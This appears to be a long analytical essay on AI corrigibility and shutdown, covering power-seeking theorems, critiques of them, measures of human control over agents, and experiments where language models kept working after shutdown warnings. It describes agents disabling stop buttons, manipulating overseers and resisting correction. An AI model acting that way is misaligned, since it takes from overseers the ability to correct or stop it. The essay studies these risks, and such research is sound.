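- **Two kinds of uncorrected outcome count as one.** The argument doesn't distinguish an agent that disabled the mechanism from one that the overseer chose to leave alone. A participant separates them and uses utility indifference to make being corrected and being left alone equally good, which removes the incentive to manipulate. Turner replies that manipulation would still be among the optimal choices.
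- **The agent cannot influence which correction it gets.** If it can, it has less reason to resist and more reason to steer the overseer towards a correction that suits it.
- **The ranking does not depend on how the world works.** Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation, drops this assumption. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* explains, it penalises an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, then escaping shutdown changes that ability a great deal and the penalty is large. Turner finds that this makes an agent accept shutdown in a narrow range of situations, and he does not consider it a solution.

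### POWER and what most reward functions favour

The general theorems begin with a definition of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions, and *V\*_R(s, γ)* is the highest expected return an agent can get from *s* if its reward function is *R*. The discount rate *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by *γ* to the power *t*. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent gets that reward for being in *s*, whatever it does next. The fraction in front rescales the total to a reward per step.

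Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state gets 1/2 on average, so its POWER there is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In a version of the three-place environment that never ends, with *γ* close to 1, the agent's POWER is close to 3/4 after it disables the mechanism and close to 1/2 after correction. Empowerment gives the same order here, with log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits after the agent disables the mechanism and 0 after correction.

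POWER depends on the distribution. If the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER of all. To say anything general, Turner and colleagues need a meaning for "most reward functions", and they get one by shuffling. They take any reward function, keep its list of numbers, and consider every way of assigning those numbers to the states. The resulting set is the function's *orbit*. The six rankings of A, B and C are an orbit, if the rewards are, say, 5, 2 and 1. The same shuffling works on a whole distribution of reward functions. For two quantities *f* and *g* that depend on the distribution,

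$$f\ge_{\text{most}} g\quad\text{means}\quad \left|\{\mathcal D'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal D): f(\mathcal D')>g(\mathcal D')\}\right|\;\ge\;\left|\{\mathcal D'\in \text{orbit}(\mathcal D): f(\mathcal D')<g(\mathcal D')\}\right|$$

for every starting distribution 𝒟. This works like a vote within each orbit, in which *f* never loses and ties don't count. In the three-place environment disabling wins by four votes to none.

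The main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, so that only their long-run behaviour matters. A long-run behaviour is a list of the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. Let *X* and *Y* be two sets of long-run behaviours that are available from the same starting state. The theorem has two conditions:

1. *X* contains a copy of *Y*. That is, one can swap the labels of some states in pairs so that every behaviour in *Y* becomes a behaviour in *X*.
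2. The behaviours in *X* and *Y* share no states with any other available behaviour that could be uniquely best under some reward function.

Then

$$\Pr_{R\sim\mathcal D}(\text{a behaviour in }X\text{ is optimal})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\Pr_{R\sim\mathcal D}(\text{a behaviour in }Y\text{ is optimal})$$

If *X* also contains a behaviour that is outside the copy and could be uniquely best, the reverse relation fails, so *X* has a real advantage.

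The proof relies on the label swap. If something in *Y* beats everything in *X* under one reward function, swapping the labels gives another function in the same orbit under which something in *X* beats everything in *Y*. Each such function has a different counterpart, so at least as many functions in the orbit favour *X* as favour *Y*. Companion results, which hold for every discount rate, show that a state with more options has at least as much POWER under most distributions, but they require stricter symmetries, which fewer environments have.

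Shutdown is a special case because models of an agent's task often represent it as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. *Y* then contains only the behaviour of staying shut down, while *X* contains everything the agent could settle into by staying on. Suppose the agent could reach and stay for good in any of 1,000 other states, and no two states have the same reward. Shutdown is then the best state to end up in under only one in every 1,001 shufflings of the rewards. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man without its usual score. Most reward functions on the game's states favour avoiding the ghosts, because death leads to one final screen while survival leaves thousands of possibilities.

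The theorem describes where such agents tend to end up, not how they get there, and gaining POWER can even be a detour under most reward functions. The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise and conjecture that optimal policies with *γ* near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

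This argument shows that maximising reward tends to lead an agent to seek control over its environment and avoid correction. It does not show that an agent built to accept correction must seek control. In the three-place environment, the agent that accepts correction gives up POWER.

### Does counting reward functions show anything about real agents?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports much worry about AI. His main objection is that the theorems assume nothing about the people who design the agent, and designers don't shuffle rewards at random. A person who meets an old lady can help, insult, mug or murder her. Most shufflings of the true moral values favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to harm her.

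He also poses a dilemma by replacing the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might see that these states are much alike and value them about equally, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If the agent would instead go to Dreamland, designers can easily fix shutdown avoidance by using Dreamland in place of shutdown.

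The second half of the dilemma seems weaker than the first. An agent drawn to Dreamland would abandon its task to go there, whether or not anyone asked it to. Soares and colleagues rule out such incentives by requiring that an agent not bring about its own shutdown. A corrigible agent has to stop when the overseer decides, and enlarging the shutdown state doesn't make stopping depend on that decision.

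Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He is right, and the conjecture about resources is unproven. But that difference matters less for corrigibility, because an agent that avoids correction has already failed to be corrigible.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied that this may be hard to do. The case therefore still has to be argued, roughly as Thorstad contends. A better reply starts from the reason for having a correction mechanism. In the three-place environment, correcting the agent to A makes a difference only if the agent would otherwise have gone somewhere else, which is true under exactly the four rankings where it gains by disabling the mechanism. This argument doesn't need random rewards, only that the designers sometimes get the reward wrong and that the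 agent scores outcomes without regard to what the overseer wants at the time.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges that last condition, although it discusses a different theorem. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the things he finds on walks, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. A request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply. Neither effect can occur in the three-place environment, because the correction there gives the agent no information and the reward doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. The argument against reward maximisers is therefore strong for agents with a fixed reward over outcomes, but it provides little evidence about agents whose goals already include heeding requests.

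### Reward and what a trained agent wants

In 2023 Turner added a warning to his three-place argument. He still thought it technically correct, but now considered it practically irrelevant to alignment because it treats a reward function as the agent's goal. In training, reward is mostly a signal for adjusting the network. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and in many cases works much like a setting for how strongly to learn from each example. An agent trained with a certain reward may come to pursue something else, or nothing that can be written as a reward function. Turner added that real policies are not optimal either.

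The theorems could still apply to whatever goals a trained agent acquires. But we would then need to know which goals training tends to produce, and we could not learn that by shuffling the rewards that designers might write down.

Turner's thesis extends the results to *retargetable* decision procedures, which need not be optimal. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can direct it at different outcomes. The share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. The thesis notes that useful training processes are often retargetable, which partly addresses the worry about optimality, but it does not establish how likely each setting is.

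Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) deal with training more directly, as Thorstad recounts. They suppose that an agent learns a reward function that fits its training perfectly, then faces a new situation where every option leads to unfamiliar states. If the learned function favours shutdown there, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that disfavours shutdown, provided *γ* is close enough to 1. Both functions fit the training equally well, because neither state occurred in it. If the agent is equally likely to have learned either function, its chance of accepting shutdown is at most one half, and that chance falls as the number of states it can keep returning to grows.

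Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Trained models learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems right about today's language models, which often handle unfamiliar cases sensibly. But the argument does not establish how they apply what they have learned to being shut down in the middle of a task.

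### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI models, tested this case directly. By Thorstad's account of their 2026 paper, they gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

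Telling the models to comply with shutdown lowered their rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when a clearer instruction said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2 per cent of the time when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

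Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar set-up, tested mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its measure of compliance is stricter, because the model's next action had to be running the command that would shut it down. Looking around the file system first counted as a failure. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
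|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown request comes after the task is done | 100% |

The clarified instructions also brought o3 and o4-mini to full compliance, over 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

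The DeepMind team concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. The user had set a task and also asked for compliance, and the model could not tell which took priority. The team does not claim that its wording would work everywhere. It found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than its own, and takes this as a sign of how sensitive the models are to phrasing.

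Palisade's researchers say they never claimed the models had a general survival motive, and they also think the models were largely trying to complete the task. The remaining disagreement is over what to call this behaviour. A commenter on the DeepMind results argues that resisting shutdown because it would interrupt a task is exactly what people mean by an instrumental incentive, and that explicit instructions merely outweigh it for now. In reply, one of the investigators distinguishes a narrow form, in which a model avoids shutdown to finish its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that training might instil. He thinks the narrow form explains all the data.

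The narrow reading fits the evidence better, especially the last row of the table, where the model has finished its task and stops every time. Shutdown at that point doesn't interfere with anything it was asked to achieve. Likewise, the agent with the stop button gains nothing by breaking the button once its task is done. The experiments therefore give some support to the simplest step in the argument, that a system pursuing a task may avoid being stopped because stopping would prevent it from completing the task.

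These experiments bear much less on the theorems themselves. Nobody knows what reward function, if any, the models maximise, and a policy that changes so much with a few words of instruction is hard to describe as optimal for a fixed reward function. The rewording may have changed the goal from finishing the problems to obeying the user. In that case, we would expect full compliance even if most other goals favoured resistance. To test a claim about most goals, researchers would have to hold the environment fixed, give models a wide range of goals that don't mention shutdown, and count how many lead to resistance. Both teams varied the shutdown instructions and kept essentially the same task.

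## Can correctability be measured as human control over the agent?

In the three-place environment, an agent either disables the correction mechanism or leaves it alone, but correctability can also come in degrees. An overseer who can redirect an agent only to A has less control over it than one who can also send it to B or C. To measure this difference, Turner adapted empowerment, the capacity of the channel from a party's actions to what it later senses.

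### Counting the policies people can install

Turner worked out the measure in 2020 and later published it in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. He models the human and the AI as two players who can change each other's policies. Each step of the game has three parts:

1. Each player's current policy picks an action.
2. A transition function takes the state and the two actions and gives the next state, possibly with some chance involved.
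3. A *policy-modification function* takes a player's current policy, the state and the two actions, and gives the policy this player will have at the next step.

On most steps the policy-modification function would return the old policy, but if the human types a new program into a working terminal, it returns the new program. The two functions describe how the world works, and neither player controls them or has to be pursuing a goal.

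An agent's *policy-modification corrigibility* is the greatest possible mutual information between the human's policy now, at step *t*, and the agent's policy at a later step *n*:

$$\text{Corrigibility}_{\text{PM}}(\pi^{AI}_t\mid s_t,n)=\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})} I\left(\pi^{H}_t;\,\pi^{AI}_n\;\middle|\;s_t,\pi^{AI}_t\right)$$

Here *s_t* is the current state, *π* with a superscript is a player's policy, and *Π^human* is the set of policies the human can think of and carry out. This formula maximizes over ways of choosing the human's policy, whereas empowerment maximizes over ways of choosing the agent's own actions. The channel in this formula also ends at the agent's later policy instead of at a sensor.

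Turner uses policies instead of actions because imitating someone is different from accepting their corrections. If a robot follows a fixed rule to jump left whenever the human does, its actions depend entirely on the human's, but nobody has changed the rule and perhaps nobody can. By the same reasoning, a stop button contributes 0 bits if the agent halts because its existing policy includes the rule "halt when pressed", since a press leaves that policy unchanged. The button contributes 1 bit if a press replaces the policy with one that stays idle, even though an onlooker might see no difference between the two machines. The figure therefore depends on where the modeller draws the line between the agent's policy and the rest of the world.

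### An example with four policies

Suppose a painting robot has a terminal through which the human can install one of four policies: paint the walls red, blue, green or white. The table shows which policy the robot ends up with when the human tries to install each one. "Old" is the robot's starting policy, which is not one of the four.

| What the robot does | Human wants red | Human wants blue | Human wants green | Human wants white | Bits |
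|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the terminal working | red | blue | green | white | 2 |
| Disables the terminal | old | old | old | old | 0 |
| Manipulates every human into installing blue | blue | blue | blue | blue | 0 |
| Manipulates humans away from green and white | red | blue | red | blue | 1 |
| Scrambles the orders one-to-one | blue | green | white | red | 2 |

As with empowerment, when chance plays no part, the figure is the logarithm of the number of different policies the robot can end up with. If the robot's interference randomly succeeds half the time, leaving the old policy in place, the figure for the working terminal drops from 2 bits to 1. Allowing more time can raise the figure. For example, a terminal that accepts one yes-or-no answer per step gives the human 1 bit after one step and 2 bits after two.

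If the channel starts at the button press, measuring control through it misses cases where the agent talks the overseer out of pressing the button. Turner's channel starts earlier, with the policy the human had before the conversation, so measured control falls to 0 when the manipulation works whatever that policy was.

Turner distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion by whether the result still depends on what the human wants. If people who like red shoes and people who like blue shoes all end up with red ones, the seller has manipulated them. In the formula, persuasion doesn't lower the score as long as the human has some available policy that would ignore it. This may be too generous, because a robot that talks nearly everyone into blue keeps its full 2 bits if a sufficiently stubborn human could still have installed the other three colours.

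### High scores without correctability

The last row of the table shows a more basic problem. A robot that installs blue when the human orders red, green when the human orders blue, and so on, never does as the human asks. It still scores 2 bits, because mutual information measures whether the order can be worked out from the result, not whether the two match. A human who knows the code does have control, since they can order white to get red. A human who doesn't know it can still change the robot's behaviour, but can't use that influence to correct the robot. Turner recognises this limitation, and adds that whether such scrambling is possible depends on the policy-modification function, which the agent doesn't control.

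The formula also doesn't account for the harm a correction may involve. In Turner's extreme example, the AI kills the human and then changes its policy exactly as the human had asked. The score is high because the AI's later policy still depends on the human's earlier one. Turner accepts that, in a literal sense, the human has corrected the AI.

In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, an online commenter asks what would happen if designers gave an agent this quantity as a goal. They would first have to choose the step *n*, or add up the scores for all steps. Since people change their minds, they would also have to decide whether the agent should answer only to the human's initial policy or also to later ones.

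A worse problem is that the agent would benefit from offering people changes that don't matter. A change with large effects may leave the agent unable to keep collecting corrections, so it has a reason to let people rewrite its behaviour in situations that will never arise. Suppose people can set which of two actions the robot would take in each of 100 impossible situations. They can then install 2¹⁰⁰ different policies, and the robot scores 100 bits, compared with 2 bits for giving them a real choice of four colours.

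The maximum in the formula creates another loophole because it ranges over everything the human could do, however unlikely. An agent could lock a person in a box with a computer that gives full control over the agent to anyone who enters the right password. Typing the password is physically possible, so the score is high unless we remove such policies from *Π^human*, and tailcalled sees no easy way to say which ones to remove. An agent could also score highly by promising to obey anyone who first enters its torture chamber.

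Turner replied that these were good points but that he had never proposed the measure as a solution. He had already written that it would not be safe for a capable AI to optimise, and he later added a note at the top to make the purpose clearer. His reply deals with the objections about incentives. It deals less well with the locked box, where the formula gives a large number to an agent that no one would call correctable, even if nobody optimises the measure. A high score, even 100 bits, may therefore mean very little. A score of 0 is more informative, because it means that nothing people can do will change the agent's policy by step *n*.

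### Comparing what people can achieve with the agent on and off

With both the scrambling robot and the locked box, information still flows from the human to the agent, but the human is worse off. In 2020, Turner had proposed a different test, *non-obstruction*, that addresses this problem directly. An agent fails the test if turning it on leaves the human less able to achieve even one of the goals they might have.

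Let *P* be a goal, written as a payoff for each way things could end, and let *pol(P)* be the plan the human would follow in pursuit of it. *V_P* is the payoff the human can then expect, given how the agent behaves. An agent with policy *π^AI* is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal *P* in the set,

$$V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi^{AI})\;\ge\;V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi^{AI})$$

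Turner illustrates this with a small game. With the AI off, the human can choose between donuts and dogs. With the AI on, the AI chooses, and it can also produce pancakes, which the human can't get alone. The human may rank the three in six ways, and the AI doesn't know the ranking, so its choice can't depend on it. An AI that always produces pancakes obstructs the human, meaning it leaves them worse off than with the AI off, under the four rankings that don't put pancakes first. One that always produces donuts obstructs the human under the three rankings that put dogs above donuts, and one that always produces dogs does so under the other three. Every fixed choice therefore obstructs the human under some rankings. If the AI instead lets the human pick from all three, it doesn't obstruct them under any ranking.

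In Turner's explanation, people want correctable agents because designers don't know exactly what they want, so they need an agent that works out acceptably for many goals. Letting people correct the agent is a practical way to achieve this, since people's choices already depend on their goals. On this view, correction matters only as a means of keeping people able to get what they want.

Policy-modification corrigibility and non-obstruction can each exist without the other. An agent might never resist correction but act so fast that the harm is complete before anyone can correct it. Such an agent is correctable but obstructive. Another agent might hide, return the small amount of energy it has used and later destroy itself. Nobody could have corrected it, but it is non-obstructive because it leaves nobody worse off. Non-obstruction therefore concerns the human's control over the world, while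 policy-modification corrigibility concerns the human's control over the agent.

Whether an agent counts as non-obstructive also depends heavily on what would have happened if it had stayed off. An agent that kills everyone counts as non-obstructive if another AI would soon have killed everyone anyway. A helpful agent counts as obstructive if turning it on happens to set off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events. Turner accepts such cases because the test concerns actual effects, not intentions. The result depends on the choice of goals as well. Every agent obstructs the goal that nobody ever turns on an AI, and one might want an agent that obstructs torture.

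### Vigilance, obedience and caution

Carey and Everitt put non-obstruction and correctability into one causal model and use it to prove how the two are related. Their *shutdown problem* has five variables in a chain. The agent acts (*D₁*), the human requests shutdown (*H* = 0) or doesn't, the agent decides how to respond (*D₂*), the system either shuts down along with any sub-agents (*S* = 0) or carries on, and the human ends up with some utility (*U*). The reward in the stop-button example, by contrast, belonged to the agent. An outcome with *U* = 0 is neutral, and a policy is *beneficial* if the expected value of *U* is at least 0.

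A policy *π* is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human asks for shutdown, the whole system shuts down:

$$P^{\pi}(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$$

- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever shutdown would be better, given what the human can observe (*pa^H*):

$$\mathbb E^{\pi}[U\mid pa^H]<\mathbb E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid pa^H]\;\Rightarrow\;H=0$$

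- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average:

$$\mathbb E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$$

*U* with the subscript *S = 0* is the utility the human would have had if the system had shut down. The definition of obedience uses an intervention, so it also covers requests the human never makes. A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, and one who always asks is vigilant whatever they know. A human who knows more about how the agent will behave can stay vigilant with fewer requests.

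Caution closes a loophole in which an agent obeys every request from a well-informed overseer but avoids shutdown by making itself so indispensable that nobody would want to ask for it.

### Why the three conditions protect the human

The main guarantee is that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof that Carey and Everitt give takes four steps:

1. Sort the situations the human might observe into those where shutdown would be better and the rest.
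2. Where shutdown would be better, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient system shuts down. The human gets exactly what shutdown gives.
3. In the remaining situations, by the way we sorted them, the human gets at least as much as shutdown would give.
4. On average, then, the human gets at least as much as from shutting the system down every time. By caution, that is at least 0.

A version of the stop-button example shows what each condition contributes. Suppose finishing the task is worth 5 to the overseer on 60 per cent of runs. On the other 40 per cent, something has gone wrong and finishing is worth −20. Stopping the agent is worth 0.

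- If all three conditions hold, the overseer expects 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.
- If the overseer fails to notice half of the bad runs, or the agent ignores half of the requests, the figure is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−20) = −1.
- If the agent has made itself hard to do without, so that stopping it costs 10, the overseer still presses the button on the bad runs but expects only 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.

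The guarantee holds on average, so a single run could still end badly, for example because the overseer had no way of seeing the danger.

The result about autonomy concerns people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt adapt non-obstruction to require that the agent's actual behaviour do at least as well as shutdown after a change in the human's values and behaviour. They consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that a human who was vigilant before the change is still vigilant after it. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

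One direction follows from the argument above. A change in values comes after the shutdown in the causal chain, so it can't affect whether the agent obeys. A change in how often the human asks can't affect this either, since obedience concerns what happens once a request has come. Both conditions therefore still hold after these changes, and the first three steps of the proof apply. For the other direction, suppose the agent would disobey in some situation. We can then imagine a human who asks for shutdown in that situation and loses so much if the agent carries on that the agent does worse than shutdown. A similar construction works if vigilance ever lapses.

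Michael Dennis had suggested that being correctable might be the only way to be non-obstructive, and the theorem partly confirms this. Turner's agent that hides and harms nobody is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers every goal a person might come to have, including the wish to be obeyed for its own sake. A hiding agent would frustrate that wish. If we consider only a few ordinary goals, an agent can leave people free to pursue all of them without obeying anyone.

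This second result does not depend on caution. An agent can be non-obstructive and still indispensable, like the one that leaves the overseer with −10 if stopped. An overseer who expects −1 does better than by always stopping that agent, but still expects a net loss.

### Shutting down at the right time without being asked

Constant supervision may be impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define an agent that doesn't need it. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if the system shuts down whenever shutdown would be better for the human, given what the human can observe:

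$$\mathbb E^{\pi}[U\mid pa^H]<\mathbb E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid pa^H]\;\Rightarrow\;P^{\pi}(S=0\mid pa^H)=1$$

The definition of shutdown alignment doesn't mention the human's request. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and almost the same proof shows that a cautious, shutdown-aligned policy is beneficial. But a shutdown-aligned policy need not be shutdown instructable, as a chatbot example shows. The user is equally likely to like or dislike the conversation. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't, and shutdown is worth 0. The chatbot can manipulate the user, which reverses the user's request.

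| Policy | User likes the conversation | User dislikes the conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone and obey | no request, carries on: 1 | asks to stop, shuts down: 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate the user and do the opposite | asks to stop, carries on: 1 | no request, shuts down: 0 | 0.5 |

Both policies are shutdown aligned and equally good for the user, but the second never obeys. Suppose the user comes to care only about being obeyed, so that, for example, continuing is worth 1 if the user hasn't asked to stop and −1 if the user has. The obedient chatbot still averages 0.5, but the manipulative one now averages −0.5, which is worse than shutting down. The manipulative chatbot served the user only while it was right about what the user wanted, and the user had no way to correct it.

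Under some conditions, the two kinds of agent behave alike. Suppose a shutdown-aligned agent is cautious, doesn't always shut down, and its decision alone determines whether the system shuts down. Suppose also that whenever the human asks for shutdown or is not vigilant, the agent can't rule out that the human needs it to shut down. Then it must ensure the human is vigilant and obey every shutdown request. The manipulative chatbot could stay shutdown-aligned without obeying because it could infer the user's taste from the reversed request. It could not have inferred this if it had been unsure how the manipulation affected the user.

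### What the definitions leave open

Shutdown instructability covers most of the informal list by Soares and colleagues, because the shutdown request has to reach every part of the system, including sub-agents. However, it only partly rules out manipulation. An agent that meets all three conditions can't use deception or threats to avoid shutdown, but it may manipulate people about other things if it also does enough good. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. An agent that meets the conditions may even manipulate the overseer into being vigilant.

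They define the property only by the agent's behaviour, whereas Soares and colleagues also consider what the agent attempts. One can therefore test for the property without looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises anything. The result applies only to the agent and human tested, since the same agent might leave one overseer vigilant and another confused.

Building such an agent is the harder problem. Carey and Everitt describe an algorithm that maximises any reward function subject to the three conditions, and its output is shutdown instructable by construction whenever some policy can meet them. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who could write that function down would have much less need for an off switch. Vigilance also has to hold with probability one, which seems unachievable for a person who gets tired and is overseeing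 a fast machine. Carey's thesis identifies the open problem of giving an AI system an incentive to provide the overseer with all the information that vigilance requires. Until someone solves it, the theorems are more useful for checking designs than for producing them.

### Do these definitions require the agent to control its environment?

None of the definitions requires control over the environment in every case. An agent that shuts down at once and never restarts can satisfy them all. It is obedient, because it is off whether or not anyone asks. The human is vigilant by default, because asking would never improve anything. Caution also holds if the human does well enough without the agent. The agent is non-obstructive, because it leaves people where they would have been anyway, and it can score the full 2 bits if people can reprogram it while it is idle.

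Non-obstruction limits how the agent may affect people's ability to achieve their goals, but not its power over everything else. An agent could run every factory on Earth and remain non-obstructive, provided that people could achieve each goal at least as well as before. Shutdown alignment requires knowledge more than control, because the agent has to recognise when it should stop.

Measuring an agent's policy-modification corrigibility doesn't require the agent to do anything. If a storm threatens the terminal people use to modify the agent's policy, the score will fall unless someone protects the terminal. An agent whose goal is a high score would therefore have a reason to protect it, and also to build more switches and connect them to things that don't matter.

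Shutdown instructability is the most demanding because it concerns results as well as the agent's willingness to stop. A shutdown request must take effect with probability one, even if a saboteur is about to cut the wire that carries it. To keep working, the agent must protect the wire and keep the overseer informed and attentive, which requires some influence over the overseer. It can avoid both tasks by shutting down before the wire fails or the overseer's attention lapses.

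Switching off is enough only if people can safely do without the agent. Carey and Everitt point out that suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off a system that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. The first system has to keep the network stable while it hands over control, and the second has to recall the other agents. How much control these definitions require an agent to have therefore depends largely on how much it already has.

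## Must an agent that protects its own correctability seek control?

An agent that switches itself off whenever its stop button is at risk gets no work done, so people need one that keeps running and keeps the button working. According to *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, giving AI models corrigibility as their only goal would also address power-seeking that emerges without anyone intending it. But a simple argument suggests that an agent with this goal would seek power too:

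1. Whether the overseer can correct the agent is a state of the world. It depends on a button, a wire, a power supply and an overseer who is awake.
2. Outside events, such as storms, sabotage and ordinary wear, can end that state.
3. More control over its surroundings lets the agent make those events less likely.
4. An agent that values the state therefore gains from more control, and will seek it.

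The general argument for instrumental goals has the same form. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it is alive, powerful, well-resourced and free to act on its own. Correctability would be one such goal. Unlike the POWER theorems, this argument concerns a single known goal, so it doesn't depend on how many possible goals favour control.

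### Testing the premises

Whether an agent is correctable depends partly on the world outside it and partly on how it would respond if someone pressed the button. A storm cannot change that response. Designers can also give the agent a goal about its own conduct. The goal "don't break the button" gives it no reason to care about the weather, while "see to it that the button works" does. Max Harms describes corrigibility as a relationship between agent and overseer that unfolds over time, so a snapshot of the world at the end would not show whether the agent had maintained it.

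The overseer is part of the correction channel, so an agent that values the channel has a reason to manage a person. Harms explores this in short stories about a corrigible agent, Cora, and her overseer, Prince. Prince likes to get drunk on Friday nights, which makes him less able to correct her. Cora is tempted to drug him to change him, since he would then be better able to correct her, but she rejects the idea as possible manipulation. In another story, she half-follows him around while he tries to relax because she wants to keep his attention. She stops only when he explains that he needs rest to correct her well. Harms counts this intrusiveness as a downside of corrigibility.

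Outside threats are hard to deny over a long enough period, but designers can influence how large they are. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) suggests building the agent and its button so that the agent would need substantial physical resources to press or disable the button. A button that is hard for an agent to break is probably also hard for the weather to break. The design also puts the software that checks for a stop message in the agent's core, where the agent's incentive to protect its reward function also protects that software. This part of the channel needs no separate protection, although a strong incentive to protect a reward function could itself lead the agent to seek control.

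More control usually lowers the threat, but it also adds things that can go wrong. If the agent posts robots around the button, the overseer must be able to stop the robots. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes an ideal agent that installs the same button on every robot it builds, but each of those buttons can fail.

The weakest step is from "gains from control" to "will seek control". Thorstad sets aside the repair and preservation of safety measures and discusses only whether agents tolerate shutdown, but his criticism of the usual argument about self-preservation applies here. Something that helps with one goal may still conflict with the agent's other goals, such as respecting people's preferences. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals and how much weight each one has. Thorstad also points out that the argument has to cover situations where the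 agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, which would defeat many of the goals an agent might have. An agent may also gain by guarding a shed without gaining by controlling the country around it. The larger claim holds only if the benefits of extra control continue to outweigh the drawbacks.

### How many guards are worth buying?

The stop-button example can show how penalties and weights determine whether the agent seeks control. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published model. As before, the agent expects a reward of 6 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it breaks it. Now suppose it also earns a bonus of 20 if the button still works at the end of the run. Without guards, the button fails with probability 0.5 late in the run, after the time for any press has passed. The agent can install guards in advance, and each guard subtracts 1 from its reward and divides the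 probability of failure by ten.

The bonus solves the original problem, because leaving the button alone is now worth 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16, while breaking it is still worth 9. This is one attraction of making an agent care about its own button. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause the press. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with the button, only about what follows. An agent with the bonus does care about tampering, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

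But the bonus also makes guards worth buying. The first guard lowers the probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.05, which is worth 0.45 × 20 = 9. A second would lower it to 0.005, which is worth only 0.9 and costs 1. The agent therefore buys one guard. If the bonus is 1,000, the first four guards are worth 450, 45, 4.5 and 0.45, so the agent buys three. In general, if the bonus is *B* and each guard costs *c*, the agent buys guard number *k* as long as

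$$\frac{4.5\,B}{10^{k}}>c$$

Making the bonus ten times larger adds one guard, and even a bonus of a billion results in only nine. So the agent seeks some control to stay correctable, but the amount is limited and grows slowly.

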